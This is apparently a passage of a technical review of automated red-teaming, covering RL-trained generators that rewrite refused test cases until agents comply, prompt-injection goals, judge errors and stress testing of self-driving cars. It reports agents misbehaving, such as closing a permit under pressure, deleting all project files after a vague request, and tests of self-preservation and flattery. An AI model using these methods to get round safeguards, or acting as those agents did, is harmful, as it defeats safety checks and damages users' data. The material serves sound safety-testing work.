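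Many of those generators never stopped refusing to write attacks. Removing their refusals beforehand helped in only one of three runs, and sampling four times as many prompts per update helped in none. In joint training, the generator may be able to learn from easier behaviours before it reaches the harder ones. The method was also sensitive to its settings. Burzyński and colleagues tried 17 settings on one hard behaviour, and only one had a success rate above 1%, at 20%. Their proposal model differed from the one in Transluce's later work, so some of the failures may come from the implementation.

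Schwettmann acknowledges that finding a prompt that elicits unsafe behaviour doesn't show how often real users would write anything like it. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) search for categories of user queries that make a model break its specification. A category can be broad enough to turn up in real use, unlike most single optimised prompts.

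### The judge's errors

Even a fairly accurate judge can mislead a search for rare failures. Suppose a target misbehaves in one of every 1,000 replies, and the judge flags every failure but also 1% of safe replies. Out of 100,000 replies, it flags 100 real failures and 999 safe replies. A generator trained on these verdicts would get most of its early reward from false alarms and learn to cause more of them if they followed any pattern.

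Judges also disagree with each other. Burzyński and colleagues had five other models score the same replies as their main judge, and any two models agreed on pass or fail between 78% and 90% of the time. When the main judge scored the replies a second time, it gave the same verdict only 93% of the time. When it was also the target model, the other judges tended to score its replies lower than it did, which suggests that it favoured its own writing. Agreement between judges wouldn't prove them right, and the researchers note that confidence in the verdicts would probably require human experts.

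### Scenarios for agents that use tools

When the model being tested is an agent, the judge has to assess actions as well as words, and the generator has to write the agent's surroundings as well as the request. *SIRAJ* (Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft project, starts with a description of the agent's tools and a broad risk, such as leaking private information. A language model then lists specific outcomes, such as leaking a social security number. For each outcome, it writes several test cases, which differ in the tools the agent would use and in whether the danger comes from the user or from something the agent reads.

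The model sees the earlier test cases for the same outcome and has to write a different one. This gave an average of 28 distinct sequences of tool calls in 30 test cases for each agent and risk, compared with 18 when the model wrote each case independently. An existing fixed benchmark had only 6, mostly because it was smaller. When Zhou and colleagues cut their set to the same size, it had 7.

Capable agents refuse many of these plain test cases, so a generator rewrites them. Zhou and colleagues first used DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, to rewrite the cases, and tested them on an agent based on GPT-5-mini. R1 had up to three attempts at each case and could see what the agent had done in the previous attempt. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, on 1,950 of R1's successful attempts. They replaced R1's long, repetitive reasoning in these examples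 with a short summary under four fixed headings, including why the last attempt had failed.

The generator was then trained by reinforcement learning with GRPO. A successful attack earned 1 point. Keeping the original risk, tool sequence and harmful intent earned up to 0.4 after weighting, and following the required format earned up to 0.75. The reward for faithfulness discourages drift from the original test case but doesn't rule it out. Among attempts in the right format, a successful attack that had drifted completely would still earn 1.75, compared with 1.15 for a failed attack that stayed fully faithful.

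The next table shows the share of initially refused test cases that the generator turned into failures within three attempts, averaged over five agents.

| Generator | Average ASR |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted to reason under the four headings | 31% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on R1's successes | 48% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned and then trained with reinforcement learning | 51% |
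| DeepSeek-R1, prompted | 45% |
| DeepSeek-R1, prompted to reason under the four headings | 51% |

Most of the improvement came from imitating the larger model, and reinforcement learning added about 3 percentage points. The trained generator only matched a well-prompted R1, so its main advantage is that it needs less compute, with about one-eightieth as many parameters and roughly a third as much text written per test case. When none of an agent's tools had appeared in training, the generator still did far better than the untrained Qwen model but worse than R1.

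The target agents used real language models but ran in simple simulated environments, without large codebases or file stores. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the judge, and in a check of 100 episodes its verdicts matched human labels 94% of the time.

### Searching without training a generator

The SIRAJ experiments also show that feedback can raise the success rate without changing the attacking model's weights. Against the GPT-5-mini agent, R1 succeeded on 34% of the initially refused cases when given three independent attempts. Showing R1 its earlier attempts raised this to 38%, and also showing it the agent's actions raised it to 46%.

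Automated auditing tools use prompted models in a similar way. Anthropic's Bloom generates scenarios for a chosen behaviour. Its elicitation rate is the share of conversations that score at least 7 out of 10 for that behaviour. Anthropic used Bloom to build tests of four behaviours, including self-preservation and flattering a user's delusions, and ran them on 16 models. Such an auditor can search more thoroughly by holding several conversations per scenario and revising its strategy after each score.

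A tester who can read the target's next-word probabilities can also change how its words are sampled to make unsafe behaviour more likely. At every step, a program computes the probabilities twice, once for the ordinary conversation and once with an added instruction to show the behaviour, and samples from a blend of the two. Suppose the next word is either "yes", which would begin an unsafe reply, or "no", which would begin a safe one, and "yes" has a probability of 5% ordinarily and 90% under the instruction. Taking the geometric mean of each word's two probabilities, then rescaling the results to add up to 1, gives "yes" a probability of 41%. The program can also exclude any word that has a very low probability in the ordinary conversation.

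The tester then needs far fewer conversations to get an example of a reply the target might really have given. But the target's failure rate is still 5%, and the tester needs the ordinary probabilities to correct for the tilting and recover that figure. PRBO's reward includes the same correction. Tilting also does not train the auditor, so each new search takes as much work as the last, whereas a trained generator can apply what it has learned to new behaviours and agents.

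## Why do generators settle on a few exploits, and what prevents it?

Reinforcement learning tends to make a generator write variations on a single attack, a narrowing called collapse. Perez and colleagues' most successful generator used the word "invisible" in most of its questions. Collapse results from what the generator is trained to maximise, so a better training algorithm doesn't fix it.

### Repeating one exploit maximises the reward

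Write π(x) for the probability that the generator produces scenario x, and R(x) for the average reward that x earns. Training maximises

Σ π(x) × R(x)

This is a weighted average of the rewards, and an average can't exceed the largest value in it. The generator therefore maximizes it by producing its highest-scoring scenario every time. If one exploit scores 1.0 and another scores 0.9, putting any probability on the second lowers the average. If both score 1.0, every way of dividing the probability between them gives the same average, so an even split has no advantage.

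Training tends to favour whichever exploit the generator already writes more often. Suppose exploits A and B work equally well, but the generator writes A in 2% of its attempts and B in 1%. A therefore produces twice as many successes, so training raises its probability faster, which makes A more common still. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same pattern outside red teaming, in which policies often narrow to a few behaviours even when others earn equal or nearly equal reward.

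GRPO can make this worse because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. In a group split evenly between exploits scoring 1.0 and 0.9, the mean is 0.95 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the advantages are +1 and −1. The advantages would be the same if the second exploit had failed completely.

### What a KL penalty can preserve

With a KL penalty, the generator maximises the average of R(x) − β log(π(x) ÷ π_ref(x)), where π_ref is the starting model. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one scenario to another can't help, so this difference must be the same for every scenario. Solving for π(x) gives

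π(x) = π_ref(x) × exp(R(x) ÷ β) ÷ Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives a proof. Each scenario keeps its starting probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

If two exploits start out equally likely and score 1.0 and 0.9, the odds of the first over the second become exp(0.1 ÷ β) to 1. The table shows the case where the starting model writes each exploit in 1% of attempts and everything else it writes scores zero.

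| β | Odds of A over B | Attempts using A | Attempts using B | Failed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 148 to 1 | 99.3% | 0.7% | almost none |
| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% | 27% | 0.3% |
| 0.2 | 1.6 to 1 | 44% | 27% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 1.2 to 1 | 6.6% | 5.4% | 88% |

A large β keeps the two exploits almost equally likely, but mostly by keeping the generator close to a starting model that rarely succeeds. A value of 0.1 works well in this example, but in practice the best value depends on rewards and starting probabilities that the developer doesn't know in advance.

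No value of β makes an exploit that the starting model rarely writes more likely relative to a common one with the same score. If exploit C also scores 1.0 but starts at one in a million, A is 10,000 times as likely as C both before and after training. The penalty prevents collapse only in a weak sense. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* concludes from the formula that it does prevent collapse, because every option that started with some probability keeps some, but that remaining probability can be tiny. With β at 0.01, the generator would write B about once in 22,000 attempts.

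Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues found the same trade-off in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024). They trained a small language model, GPT-2, to add a few words to unfinished film reviews so that another GPT-2 would continue them with toxic text. Raising β made the additions more varied but less successful. Sampling the generator's words more randomly also increased variety, but by much less than their proposed method did.

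### Paying for novelty

Hong and colleagues' own method rewards the generator for writing something new. It keeps a record of every prompt the generator has written during training and adds two bonuses to the reward. One is higher when the new prompt shares fewer runs of words with the earlier ones, and the other is higher when its meaning differs more from theirs. The method estimates differences in meaning with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers called a vector. Texts with similar meanings usually get vectors that point in similar directions, so the cosine of the angle between two vectors is used to measure how similar the texts are.

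A third term, an entropy bonus, rewards the generator for being unpredictable. Alone, it slightly increased variety in meaning and had no effect on variety in wording. A generator can be unpredictable while choosing among a handful of old prompts, so training also needs the record to identify which prompts are old. All three terms together gave the most variety.

In the film-review task, this extra variety did not lower the success rate. Against two models trained to follow instructions, the curious generator succeeded more often than the ordinary one, probably because successful prompts were harder to find and exploring helped. It also found 196 prompts that led a Llama 2 chat model to give replies classified as toxic, although the developer had reported a 0% toxicity rate for that model on a standard test.

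Some of those 196 may be the classifier's mistakes. It gave a 94% probability of toxicity to a reply telling the user that they were a language model and so couldn't become a doctor, and 51% to one that denied college football was real. A novelty bonus can reward the generator for finding new classifier errors as well as new faults in the target.

The size of the bonus is also hard to set. Suppose novelty ranges from 0 to 1 and has weight λ. A new exploit that works half the time then scores higher than a familiar one that works 90% of the time once λ exceeds 0.4. If λ exceeds 0.9, even a new prompt that never works scores higher than the familiar one. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the weights need tuning and may depend on the model and the task.

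*DiveR-CT* (2024) reports that bonuses based on past prompts encourage variety at first but lose their effect as training continues. This may be because, when the record holds 50,000 prompts, adding another copy of an old one hardly changes the average similarity.

### Giving each attack its own goal

A generator rewarded for eliciting any unsafe reply can stick to the easiest kind. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) instead assign it a specific goal. A language model first writes many goals, each with a criterion for success. The generator then has to write an attack that achieves the one it is given.

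One goal for indirect prompt injection was to make the target urge the user to exercise every day. Another language model, the judge, reads the target's reply and answers whether it urges daily exercise. The reward is the probability the judge assigns to "yes". A judge suits prompt injection because an attacker might want almost anything, and no single classifier could recognise every success. For unsafe content, the reward is the average of the judge's score and a general moderation model's score.

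The generator can no longer earn the maximum reward by pursuing only one goal, but it can still use the same trick for every goal. Beutel and colleagues found that this often happened. The attacks scored well on the usual measures of diversity, but when the researchers read them, they saw a relatively small set of tactics.

One way to keep a generator from settling on a few exploits is to have it write several attacks in a row for the same goal. The generator receives its earlier attempts as input and gets a higher reward if the next one both succeeds and differs from them. Difference is measured by the attack's style or tactics, so changing only the subject matter adds little to the reward.

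### Sampling in proportion to reward

Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, replace the objective altogether. They train a model to produce each output with a probability proportional to its reward. An exploit scoring 1.0 would be only about 1.1 times as likely as one scoring 0.9, and two equally good exploits would be equally likely. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024) applied this method to attacks on language models.

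A generator that samples prompts in proportion to their reward can still produce mostly bad ones, because they vastly outnumber the good ones. Suppose two exploits score 1.0 and 0.9, and the judge scores 1,000 useless prompts at 0.01 each. The rewards add up to 11.9, so the generator uses an exploit only 16% of the time. Squaring every reward first would raise this to 95%, with the better exploit 1.2 times as likely as the other. But raising the rewards to too high a power brings back the original problem, in which the generator uses the best exploit almost every time.

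A setting called the temperature controls this sharpening, and the 2024 study found that a good temperature was hard to choose. The study therefore used the GFlowNet only to collect high-scoring prompts, then fine-tuned the original language model to imitate them.

GFlowNet training can also be unstable, partly because many versions have to estimate the total reward of all possible prompts. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) avoids this estimate by comparing prompts with one another. It trains the generator so that the ratio of two prompts' probabilities matches the ratio of their rewards, which doesn't depend on the total. The method also filters out noise in the rewards and discourages gibberish.

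Sampling in proportion to reward spreads the generator's attempts across the exploits it has already found. *DiveR-CT* argues that this gives the generator no incentive to look for new ones, and the generator can't learn to favour an exploit it has never sampled.

### Withholding reward for known exploits

A developer can also stop rewarding a generator for exploits it has already found. Li and colleagues did this when they trained investigators in rounds, but their penalty for repeating earlier prompts depends on the probability of the exact text, so a paraphrase might escape it.

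*PIPETTE* (2026) reports that the methods it compared could satisfy their diversity terms by rewording a few strategies. As training went on, those methods' estimated coverage of a separate set of prompt-injection attacks stopped growing. PIPETTE tries to withhold the diversity reward for a whole strategy, not just one wording of it. It gives the generator one point for a successful attack, one for the required format and up to one more for a strategy that its "dictionary" doesn't cover.

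PIPETTE updates the dictionary, a numerical summary of the strategies found so far, from successful attacks during training. If the dictionary were fixed, the generator could keep earning the bonus for the first new strategy it found. Successful attacks also go into a training set, so they are kept even though the generator may stop writing old exploits once they earn less.

Another system from 2026, *CoFiBreak*, rewards new strategies in attacks that take several turns of conversation. It found 1.6 to 2.0 times as many successful strategies as the best competing method, and succeeded within ten attempts on 98.8% of the requests in AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests. However, it recognises strategies from a fixed list and can't add new kinds of attack to it.

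### One model in both roles

An exploit also stops earning the generator reward once the target agent learns to resist it. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea in a system called Self-RedTeam. A single language model plays both the generator and the target agent, with different instructions for each, and training updates it on both roles at once. *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety*, a talk about the work, argues that the changing target forces the generator to find more varied attacks and "eventually cover the entire space".

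Each round starts with a harmful request or a harmless one that resembles it. The generator reasons in private and then rewrites the request. The target agent also reasons in private before it replies. A classifier called WildGuard then decides whether the rewritten request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal.

The target agent gains points for harmless replies and loses them for harmful ones. It also gains points for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and loses points for the reverse. The generator gets the opposite of each score, so it can also win by making the target refuse a harmless request. Because of this risk, the target can't win by refusing everything. Two smaller rewards cover the format of the answers and whether a rewritten request was still harmful or harmless, like the original.

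Liu and colleagues compared this generator with one trained against a fixed target. The self-play generator's attacks were 17.8% more varied by an embedding measure. Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4o assign about 250 attacks from each generator to the 35 tactics in a published list.

| | Self-RedTeam | Fixed target |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attacks using the commonest tactic | 29.8% | 86.3% |
| Entropy of the tactics, H | 2.20 | 0.90 |
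| Effective number of tactics, 2ᴴ | 4.6 | 1.9 |

The entropy H is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each tactic's share. If a generator used eight tactics equally often, H would be 3 and the effective number of tactics would be 8.

The generator trained against a fixed target mostly wrapped the request in a detailed story. The attacks from Self-RedTeam's generator were much more varied, but five of the 35 tactics still made up 99% of them. They were also only 4.1% more varied than those of the same model before any training. Most of the 17.8% difference between the two generators therefore seems to be variety that the fixed-target generator lost during training.

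Updating the target during training may only delay the generator's narrowing to a few exploits. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) compared generators trained with and without these updates. The updates delayed the loss of variety, but by the 24th iteration attacks from the two groups were about equally varied. Updates change which exploit works best, but the generator still gets the most reward by concentrating on that one. Using several targets may help, since an exploit that works on one may fail on another. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports more varied attacks when the generator trained against more than one target.

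### What the equilibrium guarantee covers

Liu and colleagues prove that if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, the target agent replies safely to every possible prompt. They assume that the target scores −1 for an unsafe reply, at least 0 for a safe one, and exactly 0 for a refusal.

Suppose some prompt still drew an unsafe reply at equilibrium. The generator could send that prompt every time and keep the target's score at −1. Since the generator is already doing as well as it can, the target's score must be −1. But the target could raise its score to 0 by refusing everything, which contradicts the assumption that neither player can gain by changing strategy.

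"Safe" here means safe according to the judge. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will reach an equilibrium, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Their results are some way from one. Their 14-billion-parameter model initially complied with 74% of the disguised harmful requests in one benchmark, and self-play reduced this to 37%, compared with 51% when the target alone was trained on a fixed set of attacks. The success rate of a separate automated attacker that could hold a three-turn conversation fell only from 76% to 66%.

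Reaching an equilibrium might not be enough either. *The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) shows that an equilibrium can include a target that always refuses. If the generator sends only requests with no safe and helpful answer, the target gains nothing by trying to answer. In practice, the harmless requests in Self-RedTeam work against constant refusal. After training, the same model still answered 97% of harmless requests that were phrased to look harmful, compared with 99% before.

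The proof has another gap for rare failures, because it treats the target as giving one fixed reply to each prompt, whereas language models sample their replies. Suppose the generator sends only requests for which the best possible score is 0, and some other prompt gets a helpful reply worth 0.5 in 99% of cases and an unsafe one in the remaining 1%. That prompt's average score is 0.485, so the generator gains nothing by switching to it. The target never sees the prompt in training, so it gains nothing by improving on it. The two players are therefore at equilibrium even though the target still gives an unsafe reply to that prompt 1% of the time.

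*MAGIC* (2026) uses a stricter condition, a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the target must give its best reply to every prompt, including those the generator never sends. This would rule out the 1% failure. But the target cannot learn directly from prompts that never come up in training, so it would have to generalise from the ones that do.

### When the two roles share weights

La Malfa and colleagues also argue that using one set of weights for both roles weakens the generator. When an attack succeeds, one part of the update makes the model more likely to write that attack, while another part makes the model resist it. When an attack fails, the model learns to avoid writing prompts it can already resist, but this doesn't necessarily teach it to write stronger ones.

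Their alternative freezes the original model and trains a separate LoRA adapter for each role. An adapter is a small set of extra weights, at most about 3% of the model's size. When generators attacked the original model with 100 harmful requests, the 3-billion-parameter generator with its own adapter succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 18% for Self-RedTeam's. With 7 billion parameters, the rates were 24% and 9%.

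The adapters were sometimes unstable, and in one typical breakdown the model wrote only exclamation marks. The stronger attacks were also longer, at about 230 to 250 tokens (short pieces of text) compared with 60 to 90, so separate weights may have helped partly by letting the generator elaborate.

### Different wording, same weakness

La Malfa and colleagues compared two sets of attacks and found them about equally varied when measured by embeddings, although one set succeeded about twice as often or more. The separate generators repeated fewer sequences of words and used more elaborate deceptions, which the embedding measure largely did not detect.

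*CoFiBreak* identifies one reason: embeddings mostly reflect an attack's topic. In the file example, one scenario might hide a thesis in a folder labelled as temporary, and another might hide wedding photographs in a folder labelled as a cache. An embedding model could place these far apart, although both exploit an agent's trust in labels. A third scenario might also involve a thesis but have a setting that points to the wrong folder. The model could place it close to the first, although it exposes a different fault.

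Average diversity scores can also mislead, because three prompts that have nothing in common score very well even if the generator never tries hundreds of other exploits. Hong and colleagues make this distinction between diversity and coverage. In one of their tests, ordinary reinforcement learning produced varied prompts, but few of them drew strongly toxic replies. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) recommends tracking both the spread of attacks and their success rate, since either can look good while the other is poor.

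Sorting attacks by tactic comes closer to counting weaknesses, but the result depends on the list of tactics. Two tactics may exploit the same fault in the target, in which case fixing that fault stops both. A developer could check this by training the agent to resist one group of exploits and seeing which of the others still work. In a related result, *Stable-GFlowNet* reports that fine-tuning a model on its more varied attacks protected the model against a wider range of attacks.

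## What keeps generated scenarios realistic?

Varied failures are useful only if they could happen outside the simulation. A reward for failure is the same whether or not the agent will ever meet the situation in use. Training on unrealistic situations wastes effort and can teach the agent habits that make it perform worse in ordinary conditions.

A realistic scenario has to meet several requirements, and it can meet some while breaking others.

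| Requirement | Driving scenario that breaks it | File scenario that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| The scenario is possible | A car drives through a building | A file is both present and absent |
| It is likely enough to matter | Three drivers independently swerve at the car in the same second | Forty folders labelled as junk each hold the only copy of a thesis |
| A real adversary could cause it | A vandal repaints the lane markings as the car passes | An outsider rewrites the developer's own instructions |
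| The failure is real | The simulator reports a crash when two cars pass closely | The judge reports a deletion when the agent only moved a file |

The requirement about adversaries applies only to hostile scenarios, where it largely replaces the requirement that a scenario be likely. Ordinary users would almost never type a message that hijacks an agent, but an attacker who knows such a message will send it on purpose.

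### Ruling out the impossible

Developers can often write a program that checks whether a scenario is physically possible. Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, trained a generator that takes a recorded traffic scene and gives one car a new, more dangerous path. Subtracting a penalty for leaving the road from the danger score may not keep such paths on the road. A path through a building might score 10 for danger and lose 4 for the building, leaving 6, which is still higher than a legal path that scores 5.

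Nie and colleagues treat the map's rules as a pass-or-fail test. They train the generator on pairs of paths, where a path that obeys the rules always ranks above one that breaks them. If both paths obey the rules, the one with the higher score for danger minus unnaturalness is preferred.

In *From Attacks to Curricula*, Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) point out that another car can take a path that makes sense for its driver but leaves the tested car no reasonable way to avoid a crash. Such scenes are the driving version of unsolvable mazes, and training on them can make a policy overcautious. The team uses a rule-based expert driver to build examples of better and worse scenes, then fine-tunes the generator toward dangerous scenes that a driver can resolve. The expert's skill limits this check, just as the antagonist's skill limits PAIRED.

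### Rewarding likely failures

Some crashes are possible but too unlikely to matter. An oncoming driver could nearly always swerve into a self-driving car's lane at the last moment, and no policy could prevent the collision. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) therefore searches for the most likely way to reach a failure.

At each step of a simulation, their generator chooses a disturbance, such as a gust of wind, a sensor error or another vehicle's movement. A separate model, built from data or expert knowledge, gives the probability p of each disturbance in the current state. The generator receives

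- log p for each disturbance it chooses
- a fixed bonus if the episode ends in a failure
- −d if the episode ends without one, where d measures how far it was from a failure.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among episodes that end in failure, the most likely one gets the highest reward. The table shows three episodes when the bonus is zero.

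| Episode | Probability | Sum of log p | Total if d = 5 | Total if d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash after a last-moment swerve | 10⁻⁹ | −20.7 | −20.7 | −20.7 |
| Crash after sudden braking and a small sensor error | 10⁻⁴ | −9.2 | −9.2 | −9.2 |
| Uneventful drive | 0.4 | −0.9 | −5.9 | −100.9 |

A reward based only on whether a crash occurs would score the two crashes equally. Including log-probabilities in the reward puts the more likely crash ahead by 11.5. But if the penalty for missing a failure is only 5, the generator does best by letting nothing happen. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, warn that a generator rewarded for likely actions may learn to take only those and never find a failure.

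A larger penalty gives the generator more incentive to find crashes, but it still needs guidance on how to reach one. The distance d provides that guidance by giving near misses a better score than uneventful drives. Without such a measure, exploration is much harder. Koren and Kochenderfer used Go-Explore, an algorithm for tasks with rare rewards, to find failures in a simulated pedestrian crossing without using the distance between car and pedestrian. Other reinforcement-learning methods found no failures in some of the same scenarios.

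Lee and colleagues applied their method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions. They looked for likely near-collisions between two or three simulated aircraft and reported them to the development team. The generator had no access to the software's internal state, so it used tree search to choose the random seeds that determined the disturbances. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars and found that deep reinforcement learning reached more likely failures than tree search, and did so more efficiently.

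Another version of the method runs two systems in parallel and looks for likely failures that occur only in the newer one. The older system plays a similar role to PAIRED's antagonist, since its success shows that the scenario was survivable.

The most likely single path to a crash may not be an example of the most common kind of crash. If a million slightly different swerves each led to a crash and each had a probability of 10⁻⁹, swerves would cause a crash in one drive per thousand, ten times as often as the braking crash in the table. The search would still rank the braking crash higher because it compares individual paths.

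### Recovering the true crash rate

Developers can't tell how often a car will crash just from finding a likely crash. A generator can help them measure the crash rate too, if they count each crash it causes as less than one crash.

Suppose a car crashes in one in 10,000 natural trips, and a generator raises this to one in ten. Crashes are then 1,000 times too common in the generated trips, so each should count as 0.001 of a crash. If 1,000 generated trips contain 100 crashes, the estimated crash rate is 100 × 0.001 ÷ 1,000 = 0.0001, which is the natural rate.

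This correction is called importance weighting. In practice each trip x needs its own weight,

W(x) = P(x) ÷ q(x)

where P(x) is the trip's probability in natural traffic and q(x) is its probability with the generator in control. The weight builds up over the trip. If a nearby driver would naturally cut in with a probability of 0.001 and the generator raises this to 0.5, cutting in multiplies the weight by 0.002. Not cutting in multiplies it by 0.999 ÷ 0.5, or about 2.

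*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) uses these weights. Its generator sets the probability that a selected car makes a dangerous manoeuvre at a given moment, while the other cars follow patterns from recorded driving. The reward is zero for a trip without a crash and negative for a trip with one, but the penalty is smaller for crashes with smaller weights. This favours making natural kinds of crash more common, which reduces the random error in the final estimate.

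Most moments of driving involve no danger, so the generator learns almost nothing from them. Feng and colleagues removed these moments from the training data and joined the rest together. In a separate experiment on provoking crashes, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. The generator learned to cause crashes, while ordinary reinforcement learning on all the data made no progress.

The next table shows how many tests it took to estimate the crash rate to within about 30%.

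| Setting | Natural traffic | Generated traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 |

The real car drove on a physical track and reacted to simulated traffic. Overall, the method needed about 1,000 to 100,000 times fewer tests.

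On the simulated highway, the generator raised the crash rate by a factor of about 20,000, from 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ to 3.21 × 10⁻³. The number of tests needed fell by a factor of only 2,100 because the crashes had unequal weights, which makes each one less informative. The estimate therefore took about 290 generated crashes, compared with about 30 natural ones.

Importance weighting works only if the generator can produce every crash that could happen in natural traffic. If it never produces one kind, weighting can't make up for the missing crashes, and the estimate will be too low. Even then, the weights recover the crash rate in the modelled traffic, which may differ from the rate on real roads. Feng and colleagues modelled vehicles and road layouts but not, for example, weather.

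### Training drivers on generated traffic

Feng and colleagues left training on the generated events for later work, but Nie and colleagues trained driving policies on their generator's traffic. They fine-tuned one version of the generator to favour danger and another to favour realism, then blended the two versions' weights. As the driving policy improved, they gradually raised both the dangerous version's share of the blend and the frequency of generated scenes, to keep the policy from learning to handle attacks while failing in normal traffic. They report better training results than with earlier generators.

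Mei and colleagues added a model that predicts whether the current policy will succeed in a scene, so that they could favour suitable scenes in training without first simulating every one. In tests based on recorded Waymo data, their policies had fewer collisions and completed more of their routes, in both normal and adversarial traffic. Training took up to 40.6% fewer steps than with the other methods tested.

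*Adv-BMT* (2025) trained a driving agent on 500 recorded scenes with generated collisions added. Adapting the collisions to the agent's recent driving gave only slightly better results than using a fixed set, so most of the benefit in that experiment seems to have come from including collisions at all.

### When selection teaches false odds

Training on selected scenarios changes how often the agent meets each hazard. This does no harm if the agent can see the hazard, because it can learn different responses for when the hazard is present and when it is absent. If the hazard is hidden, the agent has to act on how likely the hazard is, and it learns that likelihood from the changed frequencies in its training scenarios.

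*Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with an agent that must eat either an apple or a banana without knowing which is correct. Correctly choosing the apple earns a reward of 3, correctly choosing the banana earns 10, and a wrong choice earns nothing. The apple is correct 70% of the time. Suppose a generator raises that to 90% in training.

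| Share of scenarios where the apple is correct | Average return, always apple | Average return, always banana |
|---|---|---|
| 70%, as in deployment | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| 90%, as in training | 2.7 | 1.0 |

The agent learns to choose the apple and earns 2.1 in deployment, when it could have earned 3.0. Each training scenario was possible and the scoring was correct, but the scenarios appeared in the wrong proportions.

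A regret-based method tends to keep changing the mixture, because the highest regret comes from scenarios where the agent's current choice is wrong. In the experiment, the agent had to get through up to eight rooms with locked doors before choosing a fruit. Robust PLR kept switching which fruit was usually correct, and its agents did worst. Random sampling preserved the true odds, but its agents struggled to get through the rooms. The best results came from selecting the rooms by regret and drawing the correct fruit at its true odds.

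That remedy is less useful when the hidden condition is itself what the agent needs to practise. Jiang and colleagues' example is a car that can't see black ice. If training includes ice only at its natural frequency, the car gets little practice at handling it. If training includes far more ice, the car may learn to crawl along dry roads. Their method, SAMPLR, separates the situations the agent visits from the odds it learns:

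1. Select a track by regret and have the agent drive on it.
2. At each step, copy the car's exact physical state into a second simulator.
3. Redraw the ice in the second simulator, using the true odds given what has happened so far.
4. Apply the agent's action there, and train on the resulting reward and next state.
5. Continue the drive on the original track.

The true odds of ice can change during a drive as the agent sees more of the track. In the experiment, ice covered about 6% of track sections on average, but the rate varied from track to track. If 5 of the first 10 sections are icy, the expected rate for the rest rises to 23%. The agent can therefore still learn to slow down when a track turns out to be icy.

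Jiang and colleagues tested the agents on tracks modelled on Formula One circuits. The table gives average returns over ten training runs.

| Ice in the test | Random sampling | Robust PLR | Robust PLR, ice at true odds | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural mix, about 6% | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |

SAMPLR did much better on very icy tracks and lost almost nothing in natural conditions. Robust PLR did worst throughout. It showed the agent less ice than random sampling did, probably because dry tracks allow higher returns and so leave more room for regret. Selection can therefore make an agent too confident as well as too cautious.

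The correction requires the true odds and a simulator that can restart from an exact state. A file-handling agent can inspect a folder but has no way to check whether the user would miss a file. If half its training requests contain a trap, it may learn to ask for confirmation before every deletion. Correcting for this would require the share of real requests that contain a trap, which nobody knows.

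### What an attacker could do

For hostile scenarios, the developer has to specify what the attacker controls. An outsider might be able to write a web page that the agent reads, but not change the agent's tools or the developer's instructions. The validity check can enforce these limits, as OpenAI's threat-model rules did for GPT-Red.

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) built limits of this kind into its simulation. The attacker could only send user messages that put pressure on the agent, and a separate program simulated the tools. In one scenario, the attacker pressed the agent to close a building permit while a fire-safety inspection was pending, and the agent closed it.

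A language model expanded seven human-written scenarios for each of 16 kinds of risk into 100 more. Rule-based checks and scores from another language model cut these to 60, and people inspected a sample. Across 12 agents, a judge rated an average of 47.1% of episodes unsafe. The simulator also logged whether the agent had called any tool on a list of unsafe ones. The log is firmer evidence of what the agent did than the judge's rating, but it doesn't flag harmful uses of tools that aren't on the list.

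### Small changes to ordinary requests

A scenario without an attacker should contain a request that a real user might make. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a system called AutoElicit to search for such requests, testing them on agents that operate a desktop through its screen, mouse and keyboard (computer-use agents). AutoElicit starts with a harmless task from OSWorld, a standard test of these agents, and changes a few words. In one case, it added a vague request to tidy up a project, and the agent deleted all the project's files.

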